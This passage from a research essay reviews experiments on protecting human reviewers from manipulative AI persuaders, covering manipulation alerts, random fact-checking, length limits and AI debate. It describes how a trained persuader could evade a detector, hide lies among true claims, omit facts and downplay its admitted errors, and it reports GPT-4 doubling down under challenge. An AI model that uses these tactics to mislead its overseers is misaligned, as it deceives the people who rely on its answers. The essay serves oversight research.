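The 8.6 points may overstate the harm. In the file-access scenario, people who refused an honest request usually offered something narrower, such as pasting the relevant text into the chat. In the board scenario, the warden pushed people toward the better choice even when the chatbot was honest.

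Smith and colleagues did not include an honest chatbot, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured compliance only when the chatbot was steering people, so neither experiment can show how much of its effect was discernment rather than general suspicion. There is a hint of general suspicion in the experiment by Smith and colleagues. After the debriefing, the belief that AI assistants in general have users' interests at heart had fallen more among people who had received alerts than among the others.

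### What the detectors had to find

Smith and colleagues gave their interface information that no outside detector would have. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a private plan that named at most one tactic and one hidden incentive, and the interface took its tags from that plan. The researchers did this to test alerts separately from a detector's accuracy. They had also tried a language model that read only the text, but on 100 replies its labels barely agreed with those of two human annotators (kappa of 0.010 to 0.106, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.352 to 0.486, so part of the difficulty is that people disagree about which tactic, if any, a reply uses.

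The 78% therefore estimates how much alerts help in the best case, when nothing the persuader writes can fool the detector. Reading the plan would also be useless against many persuaders that training produces, because they can mislead people without a plan that mentions manipulation. The models in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had no instruction to mislead, and the prosecutor models trained by Wei and colleagues increasingly accepted their own fabrications as true.

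The dog's classifier had to work from the conversation alone, but its task was made easier by a definition that resembled the chatbot's instructions for favoring a hotel. The chatbot was told to describe the favored hotel warmly in two or three sentences and the alternative in exactly one plain sentence. The classifier's definition of this pattern mentioned several sentences for one option and a single sentence for the other. Its agreement with the script still fell from 92% in the trial used to select it to about 80% in the experiment. Among people who got dismissable alerts, it missed an average of 1.3 of the ten scripted manipulations and flagged 4.1 of the 18 neutral messages. About a third of its alerts were therefore false alarms, judged by the script, but the alerts still reduced compliance.

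The warden looked for a short list of signs of pressure, including false urgency, impersonated authority, guilt, and pressure that grows after someone resists. But honest advisers can be persistent too. In one manipulative conversation about investments, the warden advised a participant to stay with a fund called Anchor, which had the best expected value. In an honest conversation, it treated the chatbot's repeated emphasis on Anchor as an attempt to guide the participant's answer.

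This matters for the insurance reviewer because a wrong answer about clause 12 can be calm, polite and free of every tactic on the warden's list. Approval training tends to produce wrong answers like that. A detector that looks for manipulative style applies a checklist of warning signs more consistently than she can, but the checklist can still become less effective over time.

### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

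In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, participants could click a flag on any message they thought was manipulative. Four out of five flagged none of the ten scripted manipulations. People who got dismissable alerts flagged 4.3% of the manipulations, compared with 3.7% for people without alerts, and afterward they rated manipulation as no more present in the conversation than the others did. Yet the share of steered recommendations they followed was 18 percentage points lower. The flags are an imperfect measure of awareness, since someone who has just seen an alert on a message has little reason to flag it herself, but the later rating doesn't have that problem.

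Other people noticed the chatbot's tactics but still accepted its suggestions. Across all groups, participants flagged the chatbot's claims to human experience more often than any other pattern (14.0%), yet they accepted 73.3% of the suggestions that came with them. They rarely flagged flattery (4.0%) and accepted 77.0% of the suggestions that came with it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who correctly identified that an assistant was steering their purchases still often chose the promoted product. They also cite five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation against emotional manipulation made people better at spotting it, but improved their ability to tell true from false only when it included a reminder to think about accuracy.

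Smith and colleagues found a milder version of the gap. Alerts lowered people's rating of the chatbot's ethics by 0.85 standard deviations but their intention to follow its advice by only 0.52. Of the 1,927 messages that people with alerts wrote, 40.5% offered no resistance. Fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives, while about six times as many disputed its arguments. People who resisted less moved further toward the chatbot's objective (r = 0.28), but challenging its motives was not reliably linked to which way their beliefs moved. These are correlations, and people who are hard to persuade may simply argue more.

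An alert may protect people mainly by giving them something to check. In the simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, the manipulative chatbot succeeded 23 points less often when the warden could explain its concern than when it could only send a fixed risk warning. In their experiment with people, the warden helped most with the investment, where participants could calculate the expected value, and least with hiring, where they had to weigh two candidates' strengths. Favoring a hotel or other brand was also the least successful pattern in the experiment with the dog, possibly because people could compare two named options. This is a guess from a few scenarios, but "these two hotels differ in price and rating" may be a better alert than "this message is biased."

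The gap between noticing manipulation and resisting it also affects what a persuader would learn. A system trained on acceptances gets the same reward whether a judge noticed the steering and gave in or noticed nothing, so its training doesn't push it to hide tactics that work on people who notice them. A test that measures only how well people spot manipulation doesn't show whether they are safe from it.

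### Persuaders that knew nothing of the alerts

All three teams used prompted chatbots as persuaders, and none reports telling its chatbot about the alerts or letting it learn from their effect. Wachowiak and colleagues told their chatbot to persuade the other party, with no mention of a warden. In some conversations it also had the participant's personality scores and answers to a few knowledge questions, which did not reliably help it. The chatbot that Smith and colleagues used dropped a tactic after three uses and backed off when someone resisted, but it carried nothing over to the next conversation. A script determined when the chatbot in *AI Watchdog* manipulated.

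That makes the results on weak wardens less encouraging. Wachowiak and colleagues ran simulations with seven families of models, pairing the strongest model in each family, as the manipulator, with wardens of different strengths.

| Warden | Manipulator succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| As weak as the model it protects | 13.5% |
| In between | 12.8% |
| As strong as the manipulator | 10.8% |

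The weakest warden provided almost as much protection as the strongest. But the manipulator had no reason to evade the warden, so these figures show only that a weak model can detect a stronger one that isn't trying to avoid detection.

### Training against the person and the detector together

Suppose the insurance company trains its system on the decisions of reviewers who receive alerts. None of the three experiments did this, so what follows is reasoning. A wrong answer can earn reward by convincing a reviewer despite an alert, or by not triggering one. If reviewers take alerts seriously, answers that trigger them earn much less reward, so training pushes the system toward wrong answers that the detector misses.

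A persuader can also learn about the detector more easily than about the reviewer, because the detector can give thousands of quick, fairly consistent verdicts at little cost. The detector therefore tends to replace the reviewer as the weak point of the combined defense.

How quickly this happens depends on how often the warden detects manipulation and how often people heed its alerts, which the headline results don't separate. The warden prevented about 54% of the manipulative chatbot's successes. A detector that catches 90% of manipulation would produce that figure if 60% of the alerted people who would otherwise have given in changed their minds, and so would a detector that catches 60% if 90% of them did. If each round of training reweights the persuader's tactics by how often they succeed, the first combination still prevents 47% of successes after one round and 35% after two, while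 the second prevents only 12% and then 1%. The second defense fails faster because more of the persuader's tactics go undetected at the start and the detected ones fail more often, so training shifts the persuader away from them faster.

The protection left in the end depends on the best tactic still open to the persuader. The table assumes that an alert cuts acceptance of any wrong answer to a third.

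| Tactic | Accepted without a detector | Triggers an alert | Accepted with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy pressure | 65% | 90% | 26% |
| Mild pressure | 50% | 40% | 37% |
| No pressure | 35% | 5% | 34% |

A persuader that starts with heavy pressure and learns from the results would switch to mild pressure and raise its success rate from 26% to 37%. That is still well below the 65% it would get without a detector, so the detector loses only part of its effect. If the persuader also had a tactic that was as convincing as heavy pressure but triggered an alert only 5% of the time, its success rate would reach 63%, and the detector would offer almost no protection.

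The warden could even do harm. Smith and colleagues worry about a "protective honeypot," an interface whose warnings about manipulation reassure people that it is safe to keep talking. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5. If people took the lack of a warning as approval and accepted 75% of the unflagged wrong answers instead of 65%, the undetected tactic would succeed 72% of the time, more often than with no detector.

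A weaker detector therefore keeps working only if whatever makes a wrong answer convincing also makes it easy to detect. Training against such a detector could even lead a system to give correct answers, since they may get more reward when misleading ones don't. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that this kind of training can lead a system either to be honest or to evade the detector. In the one example the paper examines closely, its lie detector responded mainly to whether an answer was true, but also to incidental features that a persuader could change without becoming honest.

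The requirement is hard to meet if the detector sees only what the persuader wrote, since a more capable system controls all of that text. Access to other information, such as the candidates' profiles or the customer's policy, makes it easier. If the persuader leaves out clause 31, which limits clause 12, a less capable model can still find it in the policy, though it has to look for it.

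## Checking claims and limiting what the persuader can say

*Checking* a claim means comparing it with something outside the persuader's control, such as a source document, a test result or a measurement. If the reviewer only reads an answer and decides whether it sounds right, all her evidence comes from the system, so to check the answer she has to open the policy and read clause 12 herself. The system can invent quotations, so a quotation in its answer is checked only when someone finds the same words in the policy. In some debate experiments, a program does this matching.

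Training on the reviewer's decisions can't change the text of clause 12, but it can change which claims the system makes, how many, where it puts them, and how hard each one is to check.

### What a random check guarantees

Suppose an answer makes 20 separate claims, two of them false, and the reviewer has time to check five. If she draws the five at random, she misses both false claims only when all five come from the 18 true ones. Her chance of finding at least one is

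$$1 - \frac{\binom{18}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}} = 1 - \frac{8{,}568}{15{,}504} \approx 45\%$$

Rewording the answer cannot lower that figure, because the claims are drawn without regard to their wording. An answer with 20 true claims passes every time, so the check helps people tell true answers from false ones without making them more suspicious in general.

The system can lower the figure by telling one lie instead of two, which gives her a 5 in 20, or 25%, chance of drawing the false claim. But if she always checks the first five claims, the system can put its lies later, and she will never catch one. The programmers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had a similar weakness because they ran only a few simple tests.

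The table assumes that a wrong answer becomes more convincing as it includes more false claims, and that the reviewer rejects any answer in which she finds a false claim.

| False claims out of 20 | Accepted with no checks | Accepted with five random checks | Accepted when she checks the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 41% | 75% |
| 3 | 85% | 34% | 85% |
| 4 | 90% | 25% | 90% |

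A system facing random checks can raise its acceptance rate from 25% to at most 45% by cutting the false claims in each wrong answer from four to one. Without the checks, the rate would reach 90%. The defense degrades gracefully, losing some of its effect and then leveling off.

Choosing claims at random is also the best the reviewer can do against a persuader that knows her habits. If she checks five of the 20 claims, each has a 25% chance of being checked on average. If she checks some claims more often than that, she must check others less often, and the system can put its lie in one of those. People favor certain claims without noticing, such as those that look odd, cite a clause number, or are quick to look up. So the company should have software choose the claims at random after the system has finished writing.

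### Where the guarantee fails

The calculation rests on three assumptions: the answer splits into separate claims, a check always gives the right result, and one caught lie matters.

An answer can quote its sources correctly and still draw a false conclusion from them. For example, it might quote clauses 12 and 14 accurately but wrongly conclude that together they cover a garden shed. Checking the quotations won't catch this error, so the reviewer also has to check the inference as a separate claim, which takes judgment.

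Unreliable checks bring back general suspicion. If a check wrongly fails a true claim one time in twenty, five checks reject 23% of entirely true answers and 42% of answers with one lie. She can still tell the two apart, but much less well than before.

The last assumption may fail because a reviewer might forgive a single false claim as a slip. If she rejects an answer only after finding two, a system that tells one lie won't be rejected, and a system that tells two has only a 5% chance of rejection.

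The system can also pad its answers. If it adds 20 true claims to the original 20, five random checks find at least one of the two lies only 24% of the time. Checking ten claims would bring the figure back to 44%, but that is twice as much checking. It is better to check the claims that the conclusion depends on. If only four claims would change the conclusion if they were false, the reviewer can check all four and ignore the rest, however many there are.

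### The effort of checking

None of this helps if the reviewer doesn't bother to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

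On small and medium mazes, the drawn route did not measurably change how many wrong suggestions people accepted. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced the number, probably because checking whether a line crosses a wall is easier than solving a maze that size. When the route appeared as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted about as many wrong suggestions as they did with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion.

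People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last study, participants put a higher value on explanations that were easy to follow and on those that came with hard mazes.

If $p$ is the chance that an answer is wrong, $V$ what the judge gains by catching a wrong one, and $c$ the effort of a check, then checking is worth her while when

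$$pV > c$$

Suppose a reviewer takes two minutes to check an answer, and catching a wrong one is worth 20 minutes of her time. Checking is worth her time if more than one answer in ten is wrong. If training makes the system right 95% of the time, checking is no longer worth her time, though it may still be worth it to the company. She might stop, and the remaining wrong answers would get through. The company could keep her checking by paying her for each error she finds.

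A persuader can also raise $c$ by making a claim harder to check. In a maze, every route to a wrong exit has to cross a wall, but a persuader could make the crossing harder to spot by drawing the route through the most crowded corner or describing it in words. The simulated AI did neither, because Vasconcelos and colleagues generated its explanations and made every wrong route visibly break the rules. Their studies show that people use an easy check, but they don't test whether a check stays easy when the persuader designs the explanation. The company should therefore decide how the evidence appears. For example, its own software could open the policy at the cited clause, so that the system supplies only the clause number.

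Forcing people to make an effort is a cruder remedy. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier research on interfaces that, for example, made people wait before seeing the AI's explanation. In these studies, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones.

Even partial access to a source can help. In *Large Language Models as Misleading Assistants in Conversation* (2024), a GPT-4 "user" answered multiple-choice questions about a passage after talking to a GPT-4 assistant.

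| What the user could see | Correct with a truthful assistant | Correct with an assistant arguing for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the passage | 88.0% | 65.0% |
| A summary | 87.4% | 68.4% |
| An excerpt | 85.2% | 70.0% |

The excerpt narrowed the gap between the two assistants from 23 points to 15. The remaining gap is large, presumably because an excerpt often leaves out the sentence that would settle the question. The users were language models, which don't get tired or bored of reading.

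### What the persuader leaves out

Checking a persuader's claims gives it a reason to make fewer false ones, but also a reason to leave out inconvenient facts. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, studied this with a game between two language models. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and chooses which to mention. The receiver then estimates all the facts, and the sender gains from some of its mistakes. Only half of the facts can be checked, and the receiver gets two to four checks in the 12-fact game and three to eight in the 24-fact game. Each claim slightly reduces the sender's payoff, and the sender is penalized when a reliable check contradicts one.

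Mahmud and colleagues reran one pairing, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver, under two other sets of rules:

| | Sender | Receiver's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Free talk: no checks, and claims cost nothing | Much more fabrication and exaggeration | Least accurate |
| Partly checkable talk | Some fabrication, exaggeration and omission | In between |
| Full disclosure: the receiver sees the truth about every fact mentioned | Little fabrication, more omission | Most accurate |

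As checking got weaker, the receiver also doubted more true claims. So for this pair of models, stronger checks both improved discernment and reduced general suspicion, which warnings rarely do.

The results of the full five-model tournament are consistent with this. Kimi K2 Thinking did well as a sender in the smaller game by fabricating and exaggerating. In the larger game, receivers caught its fabrications more often, and Grok overtook it. Gemini 3 Flash mostly left facts out, but receivers assumed the worst about what was missing, which made it one of the weaker senders.

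Mahmud and colleagues then advised the Grok receiver on which facts to check and how many checks to use, based on the most successful receivers in the tournament. In the larger game, its checking costs fell by 18.7%, and its estimates stayed as accurate as before. But the researchers tested the advice on the senders' original messages, so no sender could adapt to the new pattern of checks. A sender that learned which facts the receiver rarely checks could lie about those facts.

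Economists have long argued that withholding unfavorable facts should fail when proof is easy to provide. Suppose sellers can prove the condition of their cars on a scale from 1 to 10, and buyers assume that a car with no proof is average, about 5.5. Sellers with a 6 or better then show their proof. The remaining cars average 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 show theirs too, and so on until only the worst car comes without proof. The argument breaks down when proof is hard to provide or sometimes unavailable, because sellers with nothing to hide may then stay silent too.

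The reviewer can use this reasoning only if she already knows that clause 31 limits clause 12. The company could require every answer to state whether any other clause limits the one it cites. Leaving out clause 31 would then mean making a false claim, "No other clause limits clause 12," which a check can catch. But checking that claim takes a lot of work. If the reviewer opens one of the policy's forty pages at random, she has a 2.5% chance of landing on clause 31, and she also has to recognize what it does. A search program run by the company could do most of this work.

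### Why asking the persuader is not a check

A reviewer short of time who just asks the system whether it is sure can make matters worse, according to Walsh in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. Walsh describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers, including Kate Kellogg of MIT and Steven Randazzo of Harvard, logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

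Many of the consultants asked GPT-4 to justify its suggestions or pointed out problems with them. It first replied with more statistics supporting its original conclusion. If they pressed further, it apologized, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the conclusion. After more challenges, it used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with the user. When it admitted an error, it tended to present the error as minor.

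These replies work against the conditions that make checking effective. Extra statistics add claims, so a reviewer who can check five claims is less likely to find the false one. An apology that describes the error as minor encourages her to forgive a lie she has caught. The replies are also poor evidence of whether the answer is right. If the system says "Yes, I have confirmed this" after 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, the reply doesn't help her tell them apart.

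Downes, an education researcher, objects that the GPT-4 in the study dates from 2023 and that the business case may have no correct answer. The second objection matters more. Without a correct answer, we can't tell how often GPT-4 defended a mistake rather than a reasonable recommendation, so the study yields no miss rate. The study also doesn't show whether newer models respond the same way. But even if a newer model gave in whenever a user objected, its response would be as uninformative as GPT-4's insistence.

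Questions are still useful if they get the system to give the reviewer something she can look up. Asking "Which page?" gets her a page number she can check, while "Are you sure?" just gets her more text from the system. Walsh's advice to companies includes checking facts outside the chat and having separate AI systems criticize the answers.

### Limits on length and speed

If a persuader benefits from making many claims quickly, the company could limit how much the persuader writes. The best evidence on what such a limit would do comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of their June paper. They collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In three of the experiments, the persuader argued for a position on British policy, and the measure was again how far people's agreement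 moved on a 100-point scale.

The AI systems moved people further than every group of human persuaders did. They beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practice against the AI, study their own transcripts and see what the AI would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

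The AI lost this lead when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human speed and length.

| | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Persuasion compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |

The restricted AI and the coached debaters differed by 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. People's ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how understood they felt or how much they enjoyed the conversation.

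Hackenburg and colleagues used the restriction to find out why AI is persuasive and did not test it as a defense. As a defense, it is modest. Compared with a conversation unrelated to politics, the unrestricted AI moved people by around 14 points. The restricted AI was about as persuasive as the coached champion debaters, who moved people by 9.7 points, so the restriction removed about 30% of the effect.

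Length and speed also changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Long, instant replies may leave people no time to think of objections, in which case a delay alone would help. Hackenburg and colleagues expected opinions formed that way to fade faster, but five to ten months later, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect. The number of claims predicted persuasion well across the study's groups, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the restricted AI made roughly two and a half times as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive.

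People also did not distinguish true claims from false ones. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people were almost no more likely to think a persuader had lied when a larger share of its claims were inaccurate (r = 0.05). A limit on length would therefore weaken honest arguments along with dishonest ones, much as general suspicion does.

Its main value may be that it makes checking more effective. If a conversation contains one decisive false claim and a judge checks five claims at random, she has a 14% chance of finding it among 37 claims and a 42% chance among 12. She also has more time to check, because the persuader has to wait a minute and a half between messages.

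A persuader trained under the limit would presumably learn to use its 55 words better, perhaps by leading with the claims that had persuaded people most. The models in the experiment had no such training and no reason to evade the limit, but several still followed it only loosely. Hackenburg and colleagues had to adjust the requested length every day to bring the average down to the debaters' level. To enforce a limit strictly, a company would need software that cuts messages off, and it would have to cap the whole conversation, because a persuader could get around a cap on each message by sending more messages.

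### Showing the overseer very little

An older idea in AI safety sets a much stricter limit. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed that a person could supervise a capable AI by breaking each question into parts and passing the parts to AI assistants. He and William Saunders, who wrote about the method, considered a version in which each overseer sees only a short message in a restricted format. They worried that some of the long messages an AI could write would mislead or manipulate almost any reader, and that a capable AI might find them.

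Suppose each possible message has a one-in-a-million chance of fooling the overseer, independently of the others, and the persuader can search through all $M$ of them. The chance that at least one works is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{M}$$

That is 0.1% for a thousand possible messages, 63% for a million, and almost 100% for ten million. Real messages aren't independent, since a trick that works in one wording usually works in others, so these numbers only illustrate why the size of the set matters. If the set is small enough, the developers could also test the overseer, or a model of it, on every message in advance.

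By this standard, the limit in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment was extremely loose. A vocabulary of only a thousand words allows $10^{165}$ possible 55-word messages, compared with a million two-word messages. A limit that makes it hard to search for a manipulative message therefore has to be far tighter than one that only slows a persuader down.

Showing each overseer only a few words reduces what the system can do. Many questions need more context than that, and breaking them up doesn't always work. If one overseer sees clause 12 and another sees clause 31, each may correctly report that their clause is clear, and nobody notices that clause 31 limits clause 12. Someone has to ask how the two clauses interact, but that person also sees very little. A restriction that blocks manipulative arguments can also block a correct argument that takes a page to explain.

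The insurance company could use a less strict version of this idea by replacing the system's written answers with a form that has three entries: covered or not covered, the number of the clause that decides the question, and the number of any clause that limits it. In a policy with 60 clauses, the form allows 2 × 60 × 61 = 7,320 possible answers, if the last entry can also be "none." The system can no longer flatter the reviewer, invent statistics or hide a lie among true statements, and the reviewer reads the named clauses herself. She loses the explanation, which would sometimes have helped her understand a difficult clause. The system's best remaining way to mislead her is to name a real clause that seems to settle the question and enter "none" in the last box, which will work unless someone looks for the exception.

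## Hearing the opposing argument

The insurance company could reward a second AI system for finding exceptions the first one leaves out. Suppose the second system reads the same policy and earns a point whenever the reviewer rejects the first system's answer. If clause 31 limits clause 12, the second system can earn the point most quickly by naming clause 31, which the reviewer can then read for herself.

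In a *debate*, two advisers argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues to the judge for one answer. The consultant argues for the right answer half of the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF.

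### Why the opponent should improve too

In a debate, training that makes the persuader argue better can also improve its opponent, which is often another copy of the same model. A checklist or a warning, by contrast, stays the same until someone rewrites it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making statements. A human judge picks the winner, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

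The proposal depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." This is plausible if one false step ruins an argument, because the liar has to defend every step and the opponent only has to break one. It is less plausible if the lie fits something the judge already believes. Suppose the judge thinks that an insurance policy's summary page overrides its clauses. A debater can support a wrong answer by quoting the summary in one sentence, but the opponent then has to explain how insurance contracts work. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that on questions such as which immigration policy is better, a compelling lie may defeat the correct answer.

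Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made the premise measurable with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Let $T$ be a debater's rating when it argues for right answers and $L$ its rating when it argues for wrong ones. When two copies of that debater meet, the judge picks the right answer with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(L - T)/400}}$$

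If truth has no advantage ($T = L$), the judge is right half of the time. With an advantage of 200 points she is right 76% of the time, and with 350 points, 88%. Training raises both ratings, so she becomes more accurate only if $T$ rises faster than $L$. If $L$ rises faster, she becomes less accurate even if both sides train equally hard.

A judge in a debate also can't protect herself by being generally suspicious. Even if she distrusts both debaters equally, she has to choose one answer, so accepting the wrong one means rejecting the right one. Her miss rate is therefore the same as her error rate, so any improvement reflects better discernment.

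### Debates in front of human judges

Michael and colleagues had judges answer questions about science fiction stories they had not read. For each question, two debaters who had read the story defended opposing answers and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but each extra round lowered her score. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges, and 12 of them were undergraduates from New York University's debate team.

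Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies (p = 0.04). Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

Some of that gain may come from hearing both sides, whether or not the debaters refute each other. If consultants argued for right and wrong answers equally often, judges accepted about 88% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, which gives a $d'$ of 1.43. Now imagine a judge who hears one such consultant for each answer, with no exchange between them, and picks whichever is more convincing. Standard signal detection theory predicts her accuracy, with $\Phi$ as the reverse of $z$:

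$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(1.01) \approx 84\%$$

The debate judges achieved the same accuracy. The exact match is partly luck, and each debater had only half as much space per round as a consultant. Still, these results don't show that refutation added anything beyond a second opinion. The distinction matters once persuaders adapt, because a second opinion helps only while wrong advisers sound less convincing than right ones.

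The debaters in this experiment adapted somewhat. They saw the outcome of every debate, competed on a leaderboard, and kept playing for months, so the dishonest ones could learn what worked on these judges. But the experiment included only 154 human debates, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies. Honest debaters and judges also had room to improve. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed or misused important evidence. In a third of them, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or right after changing her mind.

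When GPT-4 replaced the experts, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant.

Khan and colleagues used the same kind of question with a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model chose the one it expected to persuade best. A program marked quotations that matched the story, and transcripts were limited to 900 words. The 21 human judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, compared with 40% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters.

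The judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. After Khan and colleagues dropped all judgments below 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges had answered 94% of those correctly. An insurance company could therefore let reviewers settle the debates they feel sure about and spend more time on the rest.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19 with 68 Americans who already had views about the disease, half of them mainstream and half skeptical. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources.

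Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Consultancy did the most harm when the consultant was wrong and the judge had started out right. Judges gave up their correct answer in about half of those sessions, and judges with mainstream views did so in about 60%.

Skeptical judges improved by 7 points with debate, as much as the others did, but they also improved by 5 points with consultancy. Their final scores were 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with consultancy, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.2, although a figure caption in the paper gives p < 0.01). The advantage of debate over consultancy is therefore well supported only for people whose general views were mainstream.

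Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. They chose questions on which about half of the judges would start with a mistaken general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn, and each person judged one debate. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). When they heard from a consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

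These results are encouraging but weaker than they look. The debate group started ten points lower, below chance, so it had more room to drift upward. The final scores are only nine points apart, which could easily be due to chance if each group had fewer than a hundred judges, as the percentages suggest. Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one question helped people answer a related one. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was not significant.

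| Share of judgments that were wrong | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 26% | 16% |
| Khan and colleagues | 22% | 12% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 40% | 30% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% | 42% |

Debate scored about ten points higher each time, but people were wrong far more often on questions where they had opinions of their own.

### Confirmation bias and two-sided explanations

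Judges in these experiments didn't know which answer the AI itself favored. An insurance reviewer usually does, because the system has already given the customer one of the two answers. Knowing this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied it with 192 people who each answered four hard questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They could talk to a chatbot they knew was right most of the time. Half first read a language model's arguments for both possible answers.

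The arguments made no detectable difference to overall accuracy, which was 73% for people who read them and 69% for those who didn't. Always accepting the chatbot's answer would have scored 75%. But people who had read both arguments moved less toward the chatbot's answer, and they were right more often when the chatbot was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that last comparison, so the result needs to be replicated.

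In a second study, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after seeing GPT-4's answer. Half also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The list did not help (73% right with it, 74% without). Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. An easy precaution for the insurance company would be to show the reviewer the two answers in random order, without saying which one the customer received.

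Reading both sides also helped in a small study by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. High school graduates judged AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. Some saw only the answer, some saw an explanation in its favor, some saw arguments for and against it, and some saw the model's full reasoning. (Another group saw a summary of the reasoning.) Their measure, *false trust*, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It fell from 47.3% with the answer alone to 40.9% with arguments on both sides. The miss rate and the signal detection measures give a fuller picture:

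| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Measured by $d'$, the full reasoning improved it just as much, but it also made people readier to accept any answer, right or wrong. The two-sided explanation left their threshold for accepting answers unchanged. With 25 people per group, however, the seven-point drop in the miss rate could easily be chance.

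A two-sided explanation is also a much easier safeguard to defeat than a debate if the same system writes both sides. Suppose the insurance system must list objections to its own answer but earns reward only when the reviewer accepts that answer. Training would favor objections that are easy to dismiss. In a debate, a different system writes the objections and loses if they fail to persuade the reviewer.

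### Optimizing the debaters

Khan and colleagues used AI judges to test the central promise of debate, that it works better as the debaters become more skilled. They built 20 debaters of different skill levels from four language models, mainly by varying how many versions of each argument a model could choose from. More persuasive debaters gained more from arguing for the right answer, and the judges became more accurate. But in consultancy, selecting for persuasiveness gave the most help to consultants arguing for the wrong answer, and accuracy fell.

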